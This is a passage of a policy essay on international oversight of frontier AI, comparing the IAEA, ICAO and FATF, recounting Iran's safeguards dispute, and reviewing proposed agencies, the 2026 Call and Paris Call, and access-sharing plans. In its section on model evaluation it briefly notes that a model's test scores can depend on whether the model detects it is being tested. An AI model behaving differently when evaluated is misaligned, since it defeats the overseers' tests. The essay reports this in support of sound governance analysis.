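| Additional Protocol | Search for undeclared data centres and training runs | Proposed |
| Referral by the Board | Report to a body that can act | Proposed |

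The only parts of the IAEA's work that have counterparts in AI are those that need no new legal power. Epoch AI doesn't need any government's permission to compile its lists of chip owners and notable models. Developers voluntarily publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec dates this practice to 2019 and suggests that the threat of legislation could push companies to disclose more. That threat might not work in a country whose government opposed regulation.

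Krawec rates the chip register low for political reasons. Data-centre operators could presumably list their servers without much trouble, but no international body can make them hand over the list. She also expects companies to be more willing if the register is kept confidential, as declarations to the IAEA are. Her low rating is therefore weak evidence against creating an agency, since it reflects the lack of one.

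Model evaluation is further along, but it resembles nuclear sampling only loosely. Two good laboratories should find the same enrichment level in the same piece of uranium, whereas a model's score depends on how testers question it and on whether it detects the test. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a UN University working paper (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), adds that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model is safe. Krawec points out that there are also no internationally agreed formal standards for AI development. Without them, inspectors could describe what a company had done but would have trouble calling it a violation.

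### Chips are easier to count than models

Material accounting works because uranium that leaves a store is missing from it. But someone who steals a closed model's weights copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. The IAEA can ask for its material back, but no agency could collect every copy of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

Chips fit the nuclear comparison much better, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage imagines inspectors who know where the biggest data centres are, check that no chips have gone missing, and make sure nobody carries the weights out on a portable drive. He thinks the comparison between compute and nuclear material is better than many people believe.

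Inspectors would still learn less from a chip register than from a uranium account. Uranium enriched to 60% is closer to weapons use than uranium enriched to 4%, whoever owns it, but the same chips can train a dangerous model one week and translate documents the next. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were running, which would require the operator's logs or hardware that keeps a trustworthy record.

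Brundage also argues that the chip supply chain is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, since "there is only one TSMC and one ASML", compared with nine nuclear powers. ASML is the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The comparison is a little unfair, because firms that enrich uranium would be a closer match for these suppliers than countries that already have nuclear weapons. But his main point holds, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. The governments with power over the supply chain could copy the NPT's rule on exports and allow sales only to buyers who register their chips and admit inspectors. This rule would not cover chips already in use or those that China makes for itself.

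### Private firms and a fast technology

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to AI oversight than it seems. Hausenloy and Dennis warn that a few private companies, mostly American, hold most of the compute and safety expertise, which limits what the UN can regulate. But nuclear safeguards also apply to private companies, because the state is answerable for them. Article III of the NPT covers nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". The same wording in an AI treaty would make both Malaysia and the United States answerable for an American-owned data centre in Malaysia.

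Companies would worry about their secrets, and the IAEA offers a usable precedent for protecting them. Its Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. According to Madden in *Viewpoint*, the nuclear industry cooperates so closely with the IAEA that the agency set aside an evening of its safeguards symposium to show how they work together. A leak may do more damage in AI, since a stolen weights file could give a rival the whole product. A similar rule would help an AI agency only if it also had very good computer security.

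A more serious difference is that AI changes faster than nuclear technology. Bombs still need uranium or plutonium, as they did when states wrote the Statute. Hausenloy and Dennis observe that a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. They also warn that training compute, the usual measure of whether a model is frontier, could become a poorer guide as algorithms improve. If an agency's founding treaty fixed a compute threshold, the agency might soon be inspecting the wrong models.

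The IAEA has sometimes changed its rules too slowly for a field like frontier AI. From 1974 it offered a simplified agreement to states with little nuclear material, and in 2005 its Board decided that this agreement was a weakness in the safeguards system. The 15 states about which the agency drew no conclusion in 2024 were still using the old text.

Article XX of the Statute also provides a quicker method, which lets the Board add materials to the list of special fissionable materials on its own, without a treaty amendment. An AI agency's board could use the same method to update its capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which agreed duties begin.

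The founders of the IAEA also agreed more about the danger, because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, contrasts this with AI, where experts were still debating whether, when and how threats to global security would appear. The gap may have narrowed, since several governments now treat some models' cyber abilities as a security matter, but a shared worry about hacking is a weaker basis for a treaty than the bombing of Hiroshima was.

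### What inspectors found in Iran

Iran's case shows that inspectors can establish a great deal but have little power to make a state comply. Wasil recounts that Iranian whistleblowers, not routine inspections, exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s. IAEA inspectors then investigated and found violations, the agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspection in return for sanctions relief. Brundage explains that the deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, long enough for diplomats to respond to a breach. The United States withdrew in 2018, arguing among other things that the deal conceded too much and that its inspection provisions were too weak.

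The IAEA spent years trying to explain uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared. In May 2025 its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recorded that questions dating from 2019 remained open. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

Iran suspended cooperation later that month under a new law, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors later regained some access, and the IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November 2025 they had visited many of the facilities that the strikes had not affected, but not the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and since then the agency has reported only one visit,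 to the Bushehr power plant in September.

The agency's last firm estimate, from before the first strikes, was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but does not know how much survived in total. In a report of 13 November 2026, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Six days later, Western governments again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Iran had by then kept inspectors out for 17 months,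 whereas the agency aims to detect a diversion within one month.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Both countries had also joined Iran in arguing that the agency had no legal basis even to report on Iran's activities, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

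Iran argues that the agency's findings helped its enemies. The first attack came a day after a Board resolution, and the 2026 war began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites, as Mint notes. The timing does not prove that the reports caused the attacks. President Trump has said he went to war to stop Iran from building a weapon, an aim he would have had without the reports. But a government deciding whether to list its data centres with an international agency would have to consider how an enemy could use the list.

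### Syria and Russia

Wasil's other two cases concern chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is structured much like the IAEA and can conduct a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia, Syria's ally, obstructed stronger measures in the Security Council. The IAEA also has unresolved issues in Syria and renewed its inspection efforts there in 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025).

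With Russia, the process stopped earlier. American officials concluded in 2024 that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons, and Washington imposed sanctions. Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council. But when Wasil wrote that November, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. Without a finding by an international body like the one against Syria, Russia could dismiss the American conclusion as an enemy's claim.

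This problem would be harder for an AI agency. Iran and Syria relied on allies with vetoes, but the United States and China have their own. If the agency depended on the Security Council for enforcement, either country could block action against its own developers, though it might not be able to block the agency's finding. The IAEA's Board passed its September resolution over Russian and Chinese objections, and an AI agency with the same voting rules could pass one over American or Chinese objections.

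### Is detection worth having without enforcement?

Wasil thinks so, because governments can act on reliable information by other means. The agency's reports and briefings on Iran in the 2000s gave them a shared account of the facts, and the sanctions and talks that followed produced an agreement. He also expects any country's compliance to rise and fall over the decades. He thinks a temporary AI agreement would still be useful if it gave researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems.

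Brundage makes a different case, based on what countries already agree on. Most governments do not want AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build. If inspectors could confirm that every large developer met a few minimum standards, no developer would have to drop its own precautions for fear that a rival had done so. The IAEA's yearly results support this argument better than the case of Iran does. Most of the agency's work reassures governments that other countries are keeping their promises. In 2024, for example, it concluded for the first time that all of Morocco's nuclear material was in peaceful use, so other governments no longer had to rely on Morocco's own assurances.

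That reassurance matters most to countries that gather little intelligence. The United States and China can study each other's data centres with satellites and spies, while Kenya and Chile mostly rely on what others tell them. A seat on an agency's board would give them the same inspection reports that the superpowers receive.

Brundage thinks inspectors could follow the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its work. He compares this to the dispute between the United States and Israel over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which measurements of uranium could not settle. Inspectors might also detect a change too late to respond. Iran's breakout time under the 2015 deal was about a year, but the equivalent for some changes to an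 AI system could be hours or even seconds. Brundage stresses that nobody knows yet, and hopes that AI auditors could keep up if all sides trusted them.

Hausenloy and Dennis recommend that a UN body build norms and consensus rather than take on technical regulation, because the UN has so little technical capacity. Since they wrote in 2023, governments have built institutes that can test frontier models, and an agency could borrow their testers. But it would also depend on voluntary access, as the institutes do, and a White House request like the one in September could delay its tests.

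## What would an oversight agency for frontier AI do?

A company or its government can shut out any agency that relies on voluntary access. Member states could prevent this by giving the agency legal powers, but most proposals would only have it write standards for national regulators or judge how well those regulators work. Only a few would have it send its own staff into AI companies.

### Setting standards, and perhaps checking them

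In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe the most flexible design, an Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would write safety standards for AI systems that pose global risks and help governments apply them. Ho and colleagues leave open whether it would also monitor compliance. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models such a body would cover.

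Common standards would help most where a government has few AI specialists. A regulator in Nairobi could adopt an agreed testing procedure instead of inventing one. Ho and colleagues also argue that help with regulation could help a country obtain the technology, because future laws might stop companies from supplying powerful AI to countries with weak rules, and companies might hold back anyway for fear of misuse or theft. Events in 2026 give this argument little support. Britain already had a government institute testing frontier models, and the US government still refused to exempt it from the June order.

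If the organisation did monitor compliance, it could do so more or less intrusively. In the least intrusive approach, governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering go further by examining whether a country has adopted the right rules, and sometimes whether it enforces them. An AI agency could also search for large data centres and inspect them, roughly as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites.

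Suppose a developer skips a required test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons. Under self-reporting, other governments would find out only if the company told its own government and that government passed it on. Reviewers of a country's rules would learn whether the regulator could have punished the company, but probably not that anyone had skipped a test. An inspector with access to the company's records would have a good chance of noticing the missing test.

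Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Governments may fear that rivals will cheat in secret, or that inspectors will pass state secrets to an adversary. Automated monitoring, perhaps by AI, might track a large training run without exposing its secrets. But negotiators struggled to agree on how to verify limits on chemical weapons, and never agreed on how to do so for biological weapons.

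Speed is another difficulty, because international bodies usually write standards slowly and AI developers release new models every few months. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups may have to act first on urgent risks, either states with frontier developers or like-minded states with relevant expertise. Most non-superpower states would then have no part in writing the first rules. Smaller groups decide more quickly, but they may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

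### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states by checking whether their regulation met agreed minimum standards. A company would normally deal with its national regulator, which would apply national law.

The certificate would matter because members would make trade depend on it. Each member would pass a law banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Members could also stop exporting AI inputs, such as advanced chips, to those countries.

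A middle-income country might have one company that trains frontier models and a regulator that can read the company's test results but cannot stop a release. Schwab and colleagues found this weakness in almost every government evaluation body they studied. The agreed standard requires a power to stop unsafe releases, so the organisation would refuse the certificate, and the company could no longer sell its model in member states. A local car-parts maker whose engineers use the model to design brakes would also lose customers, because the ban covers goods made with the model. If members had adopted the export rule, the AI company also could not buy new advanced chips from them. It could keep training models on its existing chips, but it would fall behind competitors with newer ones.

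The car-parts maker now has a reason to lobby for a stronger AI regulator. Parliament gives the regulator the missing power. The government has few qualified inspectors, so it asks the international body to monitor the company on its behalf. Trager and colleagues suggest this service as a way for developing countries to take part cheaply. The international body then issues the certificate, and trade resumes.

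Trager and colleagues also suggest that, after some lead time, a state should have to write the trade bans into its own law before it can qualify. Governments often hesitate to impose sanctions because each would rather let others bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that stopped enforcing the bans would risk losing its own certificate, so members could safely stop only by agreeing to stop together.

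Customs officers would struggle to apply the import ban. They cannot tell by inspecting a brake disc which AI model its designer used, and an engineer can run an open-weight model on a local machine without creating a trade record. Exporters would have to document the AI they used, and someone would have to check those records. The chip ban would be more practical, since chips are easier to track.

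The bans would also put the most pressure on small economies. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, members would have to ban goods and software made with American AI, including products their own firms rely on, and few governments would do that. The threat is therefore doubtful against the United States and China, which build almost all frontier models, though it is credible against countries such as Chile or Malaysia, which build none.

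In return for accepting certification, the United States and China could keep foreign inspectors out of their companies. Each could design its own regulator to protect industrial secrets, which Trager and colleagues consider an advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA. But other states would get less information. They would know that the American regulator had adequate powers, but not necessarily what it had found inside a particular company.

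The scheme covers only civilian AI, which excludes anything built under a government's direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because private companies do most frontier development and because military arms control would take longer. A government could therefore avoid oversight by bringing a project under its own authority. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, or to start with a small group if a wide agreement proved too slow, but three years later no such organisation exists.

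### How aviation and banking do it

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), leaves each state to certify its own aircraft and crews. Under Article 33, other states must recognise those certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO.

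ICAO audits how well governments oversee aviation safety, but other governments decide what to do about a poor regulator. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones until the agency restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. The penalty worked because Mexican airlines needed the American market. An AI agency would often need a penalty that other countries could impose on the United States.

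The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, operates without a treaty. Its members agree on recommendations, send experts to evaluate one another, and publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then examine payments involving those countries more closely, or avoid them altogether. Ho and colleagues point out that many states outside the FATF follow its standards because they see them as in their own interest.

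Both schemes have a natural point of enforcement, because aircraft have to land and most international payments pass through a bank. Cloud companies could play a similar role for AI models that run in their data centres, but no intermediary controls access to a model that users have already downloaded. ICAO and the FATF also audit countries against detailed standards. Governments would have to write equivalent standards for frontier AI before an agency could audit anyone against them.

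### Requests from OpenAI and from scientists

OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a more intrusive body in their May 2023 statement, *Governance of Superintelligence*. It could inspect and restrict any AI project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. Unlike the certification scheme, it would act on companies directly, so a weak national regulator would matter less. The founders thought companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the system before countries made it law.

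In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, again proposed an international agency. That May, OpenAI supported a US-led body that would include China. Chinese membership would bring nearly all frontier developers within its reach. American leadership is less attractive to a country worried about its access to frontier AI, because the US government put Anthropic's models under export controls in June.

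About 400 scientists joined the calls for an agency in a letter of 13 October 2026. Their support is useful partly because a company that asks for regulation may also want to restrain its competitors. Neither scientists nor companies can create an agency, but governments had begun their own effort three weeks before the letter.

### What the Call asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which makes three requests to different groups. It asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards,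 share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

The remaining request is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Call at its launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Unlike the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations, the Call included African countries (Kenya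 and South Africa), but no Latin American country was among the first signatories.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the Call's first backers, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. India, Japan and South Korea were also missing, so of the middle powers on ECFR's list, only Australia, Canada and the European Union, through its Commission, backed the Call at the start. Nine more countries soon joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. By 28 October more than 30 states supported the Call, as Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate* reported from Moldova. The United States and China were still not among them.

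The signatories left most of the hard questions for later. They asked companies for "mandatory" testing but did not say who would make it mandatory, what would happen to a company that refused, or who would decide whether an evaluator is qualified. An institution that could "enable verification" might employ its own inspectors or might only publish methods for national institutes to use. Guterres welcomed the initiative, but Hindustan Times notes that the Call creates no agency, binding testing regime or technical thresholds.

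Thresholds are the most original part of the request, but they require testing and reporting to work. Suppose governments agree to meet whenever a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Someone has to test for that ability, and the developer has to report the result, possibly months before release. Without a duty to report, governments might first learn about the model from the press. The Call doesn't specify what governments could decide once they met.

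Despite its title, the Call mainly requests oversight. It would not give any government or agency the power to block a training run or a release. It also contains little about access to models. The signatories say that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, but their specific requests for every region are for expertise and evaluation. A hospital in Kenya, for example, would get better information about frontier models but would have no stronger claim to use one.

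Støre and Stubb convened the group online on 28 October, with leaders from 31 countries taking part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot programme in which interested countries would securely share reports of AI incidents, including near misses. He took the idea from aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes. The programme would be easier to start than an inspectorate because it doesn't need the superpowers' agreement, although the companies with the most to report are American and Chinese.

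Moldova was dealing with a large cyberattack that had probably involved AI, and its president, Maia Sandu, stressed access to defensive tools and expertise, Deschide.md reported. Leaders also discussed common principles that every state could accept and developers could apply. They left discussion of possible international mechanisms to experts from interested countries, according to Cotidianul.

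### The UN bodies already in place

The UN has been working towards a role in AI for several years. Guterres called for AI controls in 2017, according to a UN timeline. His advisory body called for global governance of AI in 2023, and the Global Digital Compact of 2024 helped provide a mandate for it. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted terms of reference for two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

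The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and review existing research. According to the UN, they warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm". The Dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy and exchange experience. Neither body can inspect a data centre, demand a company's test results or order anyone to change a model.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a body similar to the Panel, a Commission on Frontier AI, as a separate institution modelled on the UN's climate panel. Ho and colleagues thought it worthwhile but doubted that it could build scientific consensus, because there was so little research on advanced AI to review. By comparison, the climate panel's latest assessment at the time had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. AI research has grown since then, but a panel that relies on published work still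 cannot review what companies don't publish.

These bodies could still do part of what the Call describes. The Panel's experts could propose capability thresholds and revise them as models improve. The Dialogue gives governments a place to meet, although an annual meeting would be too slow for an emergency. No UN body is responsible for the verification the Call describes, so governments would have to give an existing body new powers or create another one.

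### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety, partly by video, and participants signed a separate text, the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The US Treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

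The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository. This could help a state such as Sierra Leone compare models without running its own tests. The repository will probably leave out the most detailed results on cyberattacks and biological weapons, because governments and companies are likely to treat those results as sensitive.

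Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". Those arrangements include the voluntary agreements that failed to bring Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute in September. A company could therefore keep this promise and still exclude an allied government from its tests.

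In another commitment that goes further than the Call, developers agreed to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers models before release, when outsiders usually know least about them, but not downloaded copies of open-weight models. The signatories also agreed to improve the reporting of serious incidents. Their agreement to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help is more tentative than the Call's request for an institution.

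Much like the certification scheme, the text leaves enforcement to national authorities, but it provides no one to check them. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the content, but told Global News that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

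Their criticism is fair if the test is whether the Paris Call can restrain a company. But it did bring in Britain, France and Japan, which were not among the Call's first signatories, and it committed some frontier developers by name. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews. A country with this view may willingly share test results but resist an agency that certifies its laws.

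On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation between their AI testing bodies and to look for ways their countries' initiatives could support each other internationally, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain also plans to make AI a leading subject of its G20 presidency in 2027, which would bring the discussion to a group that includes both the United States and China.

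### How the designs would handle one dangerous model

| Design | Members | What prompts action | Powers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organisation of Ho and colleagues | States, possibly with companies and others | Not fixed | Set standards, help apply them, perhaps monitor | Possibly import bans or loss of access to AI and compute |
| Certification by Trager and colleagues | States, perhaps a small group at first | A country's rules fall below the minimum | Certify countries; monitor companies on request | Members' trade bans |
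| OpenAI founders' authority | Not specified | A project passes a capability or resource threshold | Inspect, audit, restrict deployment | Restrictions on the company |
| Institution in the Call | UN member states | A model crosses a capability threshold | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | None stated |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Experts; UN member states | Regular schedule | Review research; discuss policy | None |
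| Paris Call | Governments and companies that sign | A new evaluation or a serious incident | Share findings and warnings | None stated |

These designs would have applied differently to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April 2026. Under the OpenAI founders' proposal, international inspectors could have examined the model before anyone outside the company used it. They could then have approved Anthropic's release plan, narrowed it, or blocked it.

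A certification body would have had little to do in April. It judges a country's rules, so if the United States already had a certificate, one unusually capable model would not have prompted a new decision. The American regulator would have handled the model, and foreign governments would have had to trust that regulator or wait for the next review of its performance.

The institution described in the Call would have brought governments together if Mythos had crossed an agreed threshold. They might have compared test results and discussed which hospitals, banks and power companies most needed help repairing their software. A Kenyan minister could have made the case for organisations in Africa. But Anthropic would still have chosen the partners, under whatever pressure the White House applied.

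The same limit applies to the rest of the table. Inspectors could stop a dangerous release but could not make a company serve a particular country. A certificate would remove one reason for other states to refuse trade, but it would not require any company to sell or any supplier state to allow the sale. Even if all these bodies had existed in June, the United States could still have ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, unless it had separately promised not to.

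## How could access be guaranteed to states that do not build?

Under several proposals, the countries that build frontier AI would promise to share it with others. Some are aid schemes for poor countries. Others are bargains in which recipients get access in return for accepting safety rules or helping to pay for the models. The proposals describe in some detail what recipients would have to do to qualify, but give much less detail about what would happen if a supplier state stopped the service, as the United States did in June 2026.

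### Why would builders share?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three motives behind calls to share AI's benefits: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the interests of the countries that build AI. Builders can share computing power and other resources, access to finished models, or some of the money they earn.

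A state's motive for sharing AI affects what recipients can count on. If Washington subsidises a model to raise Kenyan farmers' incomes, a budget cut could end the subsidy. If it does so to keep the farmers from using a Chinese model, the subsidy may last as long as the rivalry with China, but it may come with political demands. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests.

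There is also a moral case for access. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

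One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments rests on human rights. If a technology is the only way to secure food, health care or another basic need, they think the urgency of that need usually overrides the owner's right to exclusive control. They concede that AI may not yet be necessary in this sense for most ordinary uses, and that the argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, so it supports Rwanda's claim more than Norway's. Some of their other arguments also cover richer countries, but a claim to benefit from AI does not entitle a country to uninterrupted access to the newest model. A rich country that wants such access will probably have to bargain for it.

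### What the plans would supply

The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues propose would act as a public buyer, contracting with frontier developers for access to their models or paying for new systems, and then setting prices that its members could afford. Price and language can limit access, and Ho and colleagues point out that companies may also restrict users' direct access to a model to prevent imitation, which rules out some valuable adaptations. For Kenyan clinics, the Collaborative might commission a model that works well in Swahili and subsidise its use.

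Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that countries could earn membership by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use. The Collaborative could use its models to repair software in members' critical infrastructure. Its members could decide who took part, whereas Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing. But the Collaborative would still need the supplier state's permission, unless it developed its own models elsewhere.

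In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024), a former OpenAI employee, proposes a bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. Recipients could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to take the lead in deciding what the richer members should offer. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of frontier chips and models.

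O'Keefe also suggests that the allies could formalise how they coordinate export controls, with procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". This part of his plan bears most directly on the June order, because a rule requiring Washington to consult its partners first would have given Britain a hearing before the shutdown. O'Keefe doesn't say whether the partners could have stopped it.

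In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes combining an agreement on chips with a partnership to supply models. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that meet an international agency's standards for regulating frontier AI. He expects the threat of losing access to work because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to protect itself for long by stockpiling them. He and his co-authors estimate that these chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so the rule would not affect most of the chip trade.

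The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly pay for frontier models. Users in member countries could use a model through a central service, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country. Belfield compares sending out the weights to a central uranium enrichment plant shipping fuel to power stations under inspection.

Belfield models the financing on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the size of an ally's contribution affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets the aircraft. He expects the US government to make the final decisions and to notify or consult its partners, who could leave if they disagreed. An ally might therefore pay billions and still depend on the government that issued the June order. Its best protection would be Washington's need for its money, chips or engineers for the next model.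 Countries with little to contribute would have less protection, and Belfield leaves the question of their bargaining power to further research.

The proposal in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) relies less on American companies. The paper, prepared with help from Anthropic's Claude, divides AI governance into three layers. Binding international rules would cover only extreme risks from the most powerful systems, such as loss of human control. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and would decide everything else for themselves. Stauffacher takes the idea from bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on special standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system.

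Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject the binding rules unless they get access in the same deal. He points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of nuclear cooperation, which many developing countries think the nuclear suppliers never properly kept. He wants AI access to be "real, funded, and early". Countries would adapt open models to their own languages and services, share regional computing centres, and treat some open models as public goods. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers published its weights, data and training methods.

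Countries could keep the open models they had downloaded, but the developers could stop publishing new versions. Stauffacher's plan also gives countries no claim to closed models such as Mythos.

| Plan | Who supplies | What they supply | What recipients must do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | AI companies, or the Collaborative itself | Models, training and infrastructure | Possibly join a governance agreement and use AI peacefully | Member states and development programmes, perhaps with companies |
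| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies | A choice of access, computing capacity, skills or cash | Regulate frontier AI and help keep dangerous systems from non-members | Countries that gain most from AI; overall budget unsettled |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing countries | Permission to buy advanced chips | Meet the agency's standards | The buyers |
| US-led partnership | The partnership | A central service, or weights held by licensed bodies | Be an ally and meet strict security rules | Allied governments, companies and investors |
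| Three-layer plan | Open-model developers and regional computing centres | Open models, compute and help in adapting models | Accept binding rules on extreme risks | Development banks and other international funds |

### A fuel reserve and a vaccine pool

The IAEA already keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel for nuclear power stations, in case supply is interrupted for political reasons. The bank is at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan and holds up to 90 tonnes, enough for a typical large reactor to power a big city for about three years. Donors gave $150 million to set it up and run it for 20 years. The IAEA's Board approved the bank in December 2010, but the first uranium didn't arrive until October 2019.

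A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan only if its supply has failed and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities and have no unresolved safeguards problems before the IAEA's Board. It pays the market price in advance, so the bank protects it against a cut-off but not against high prices. The IAEA had to sign transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked.

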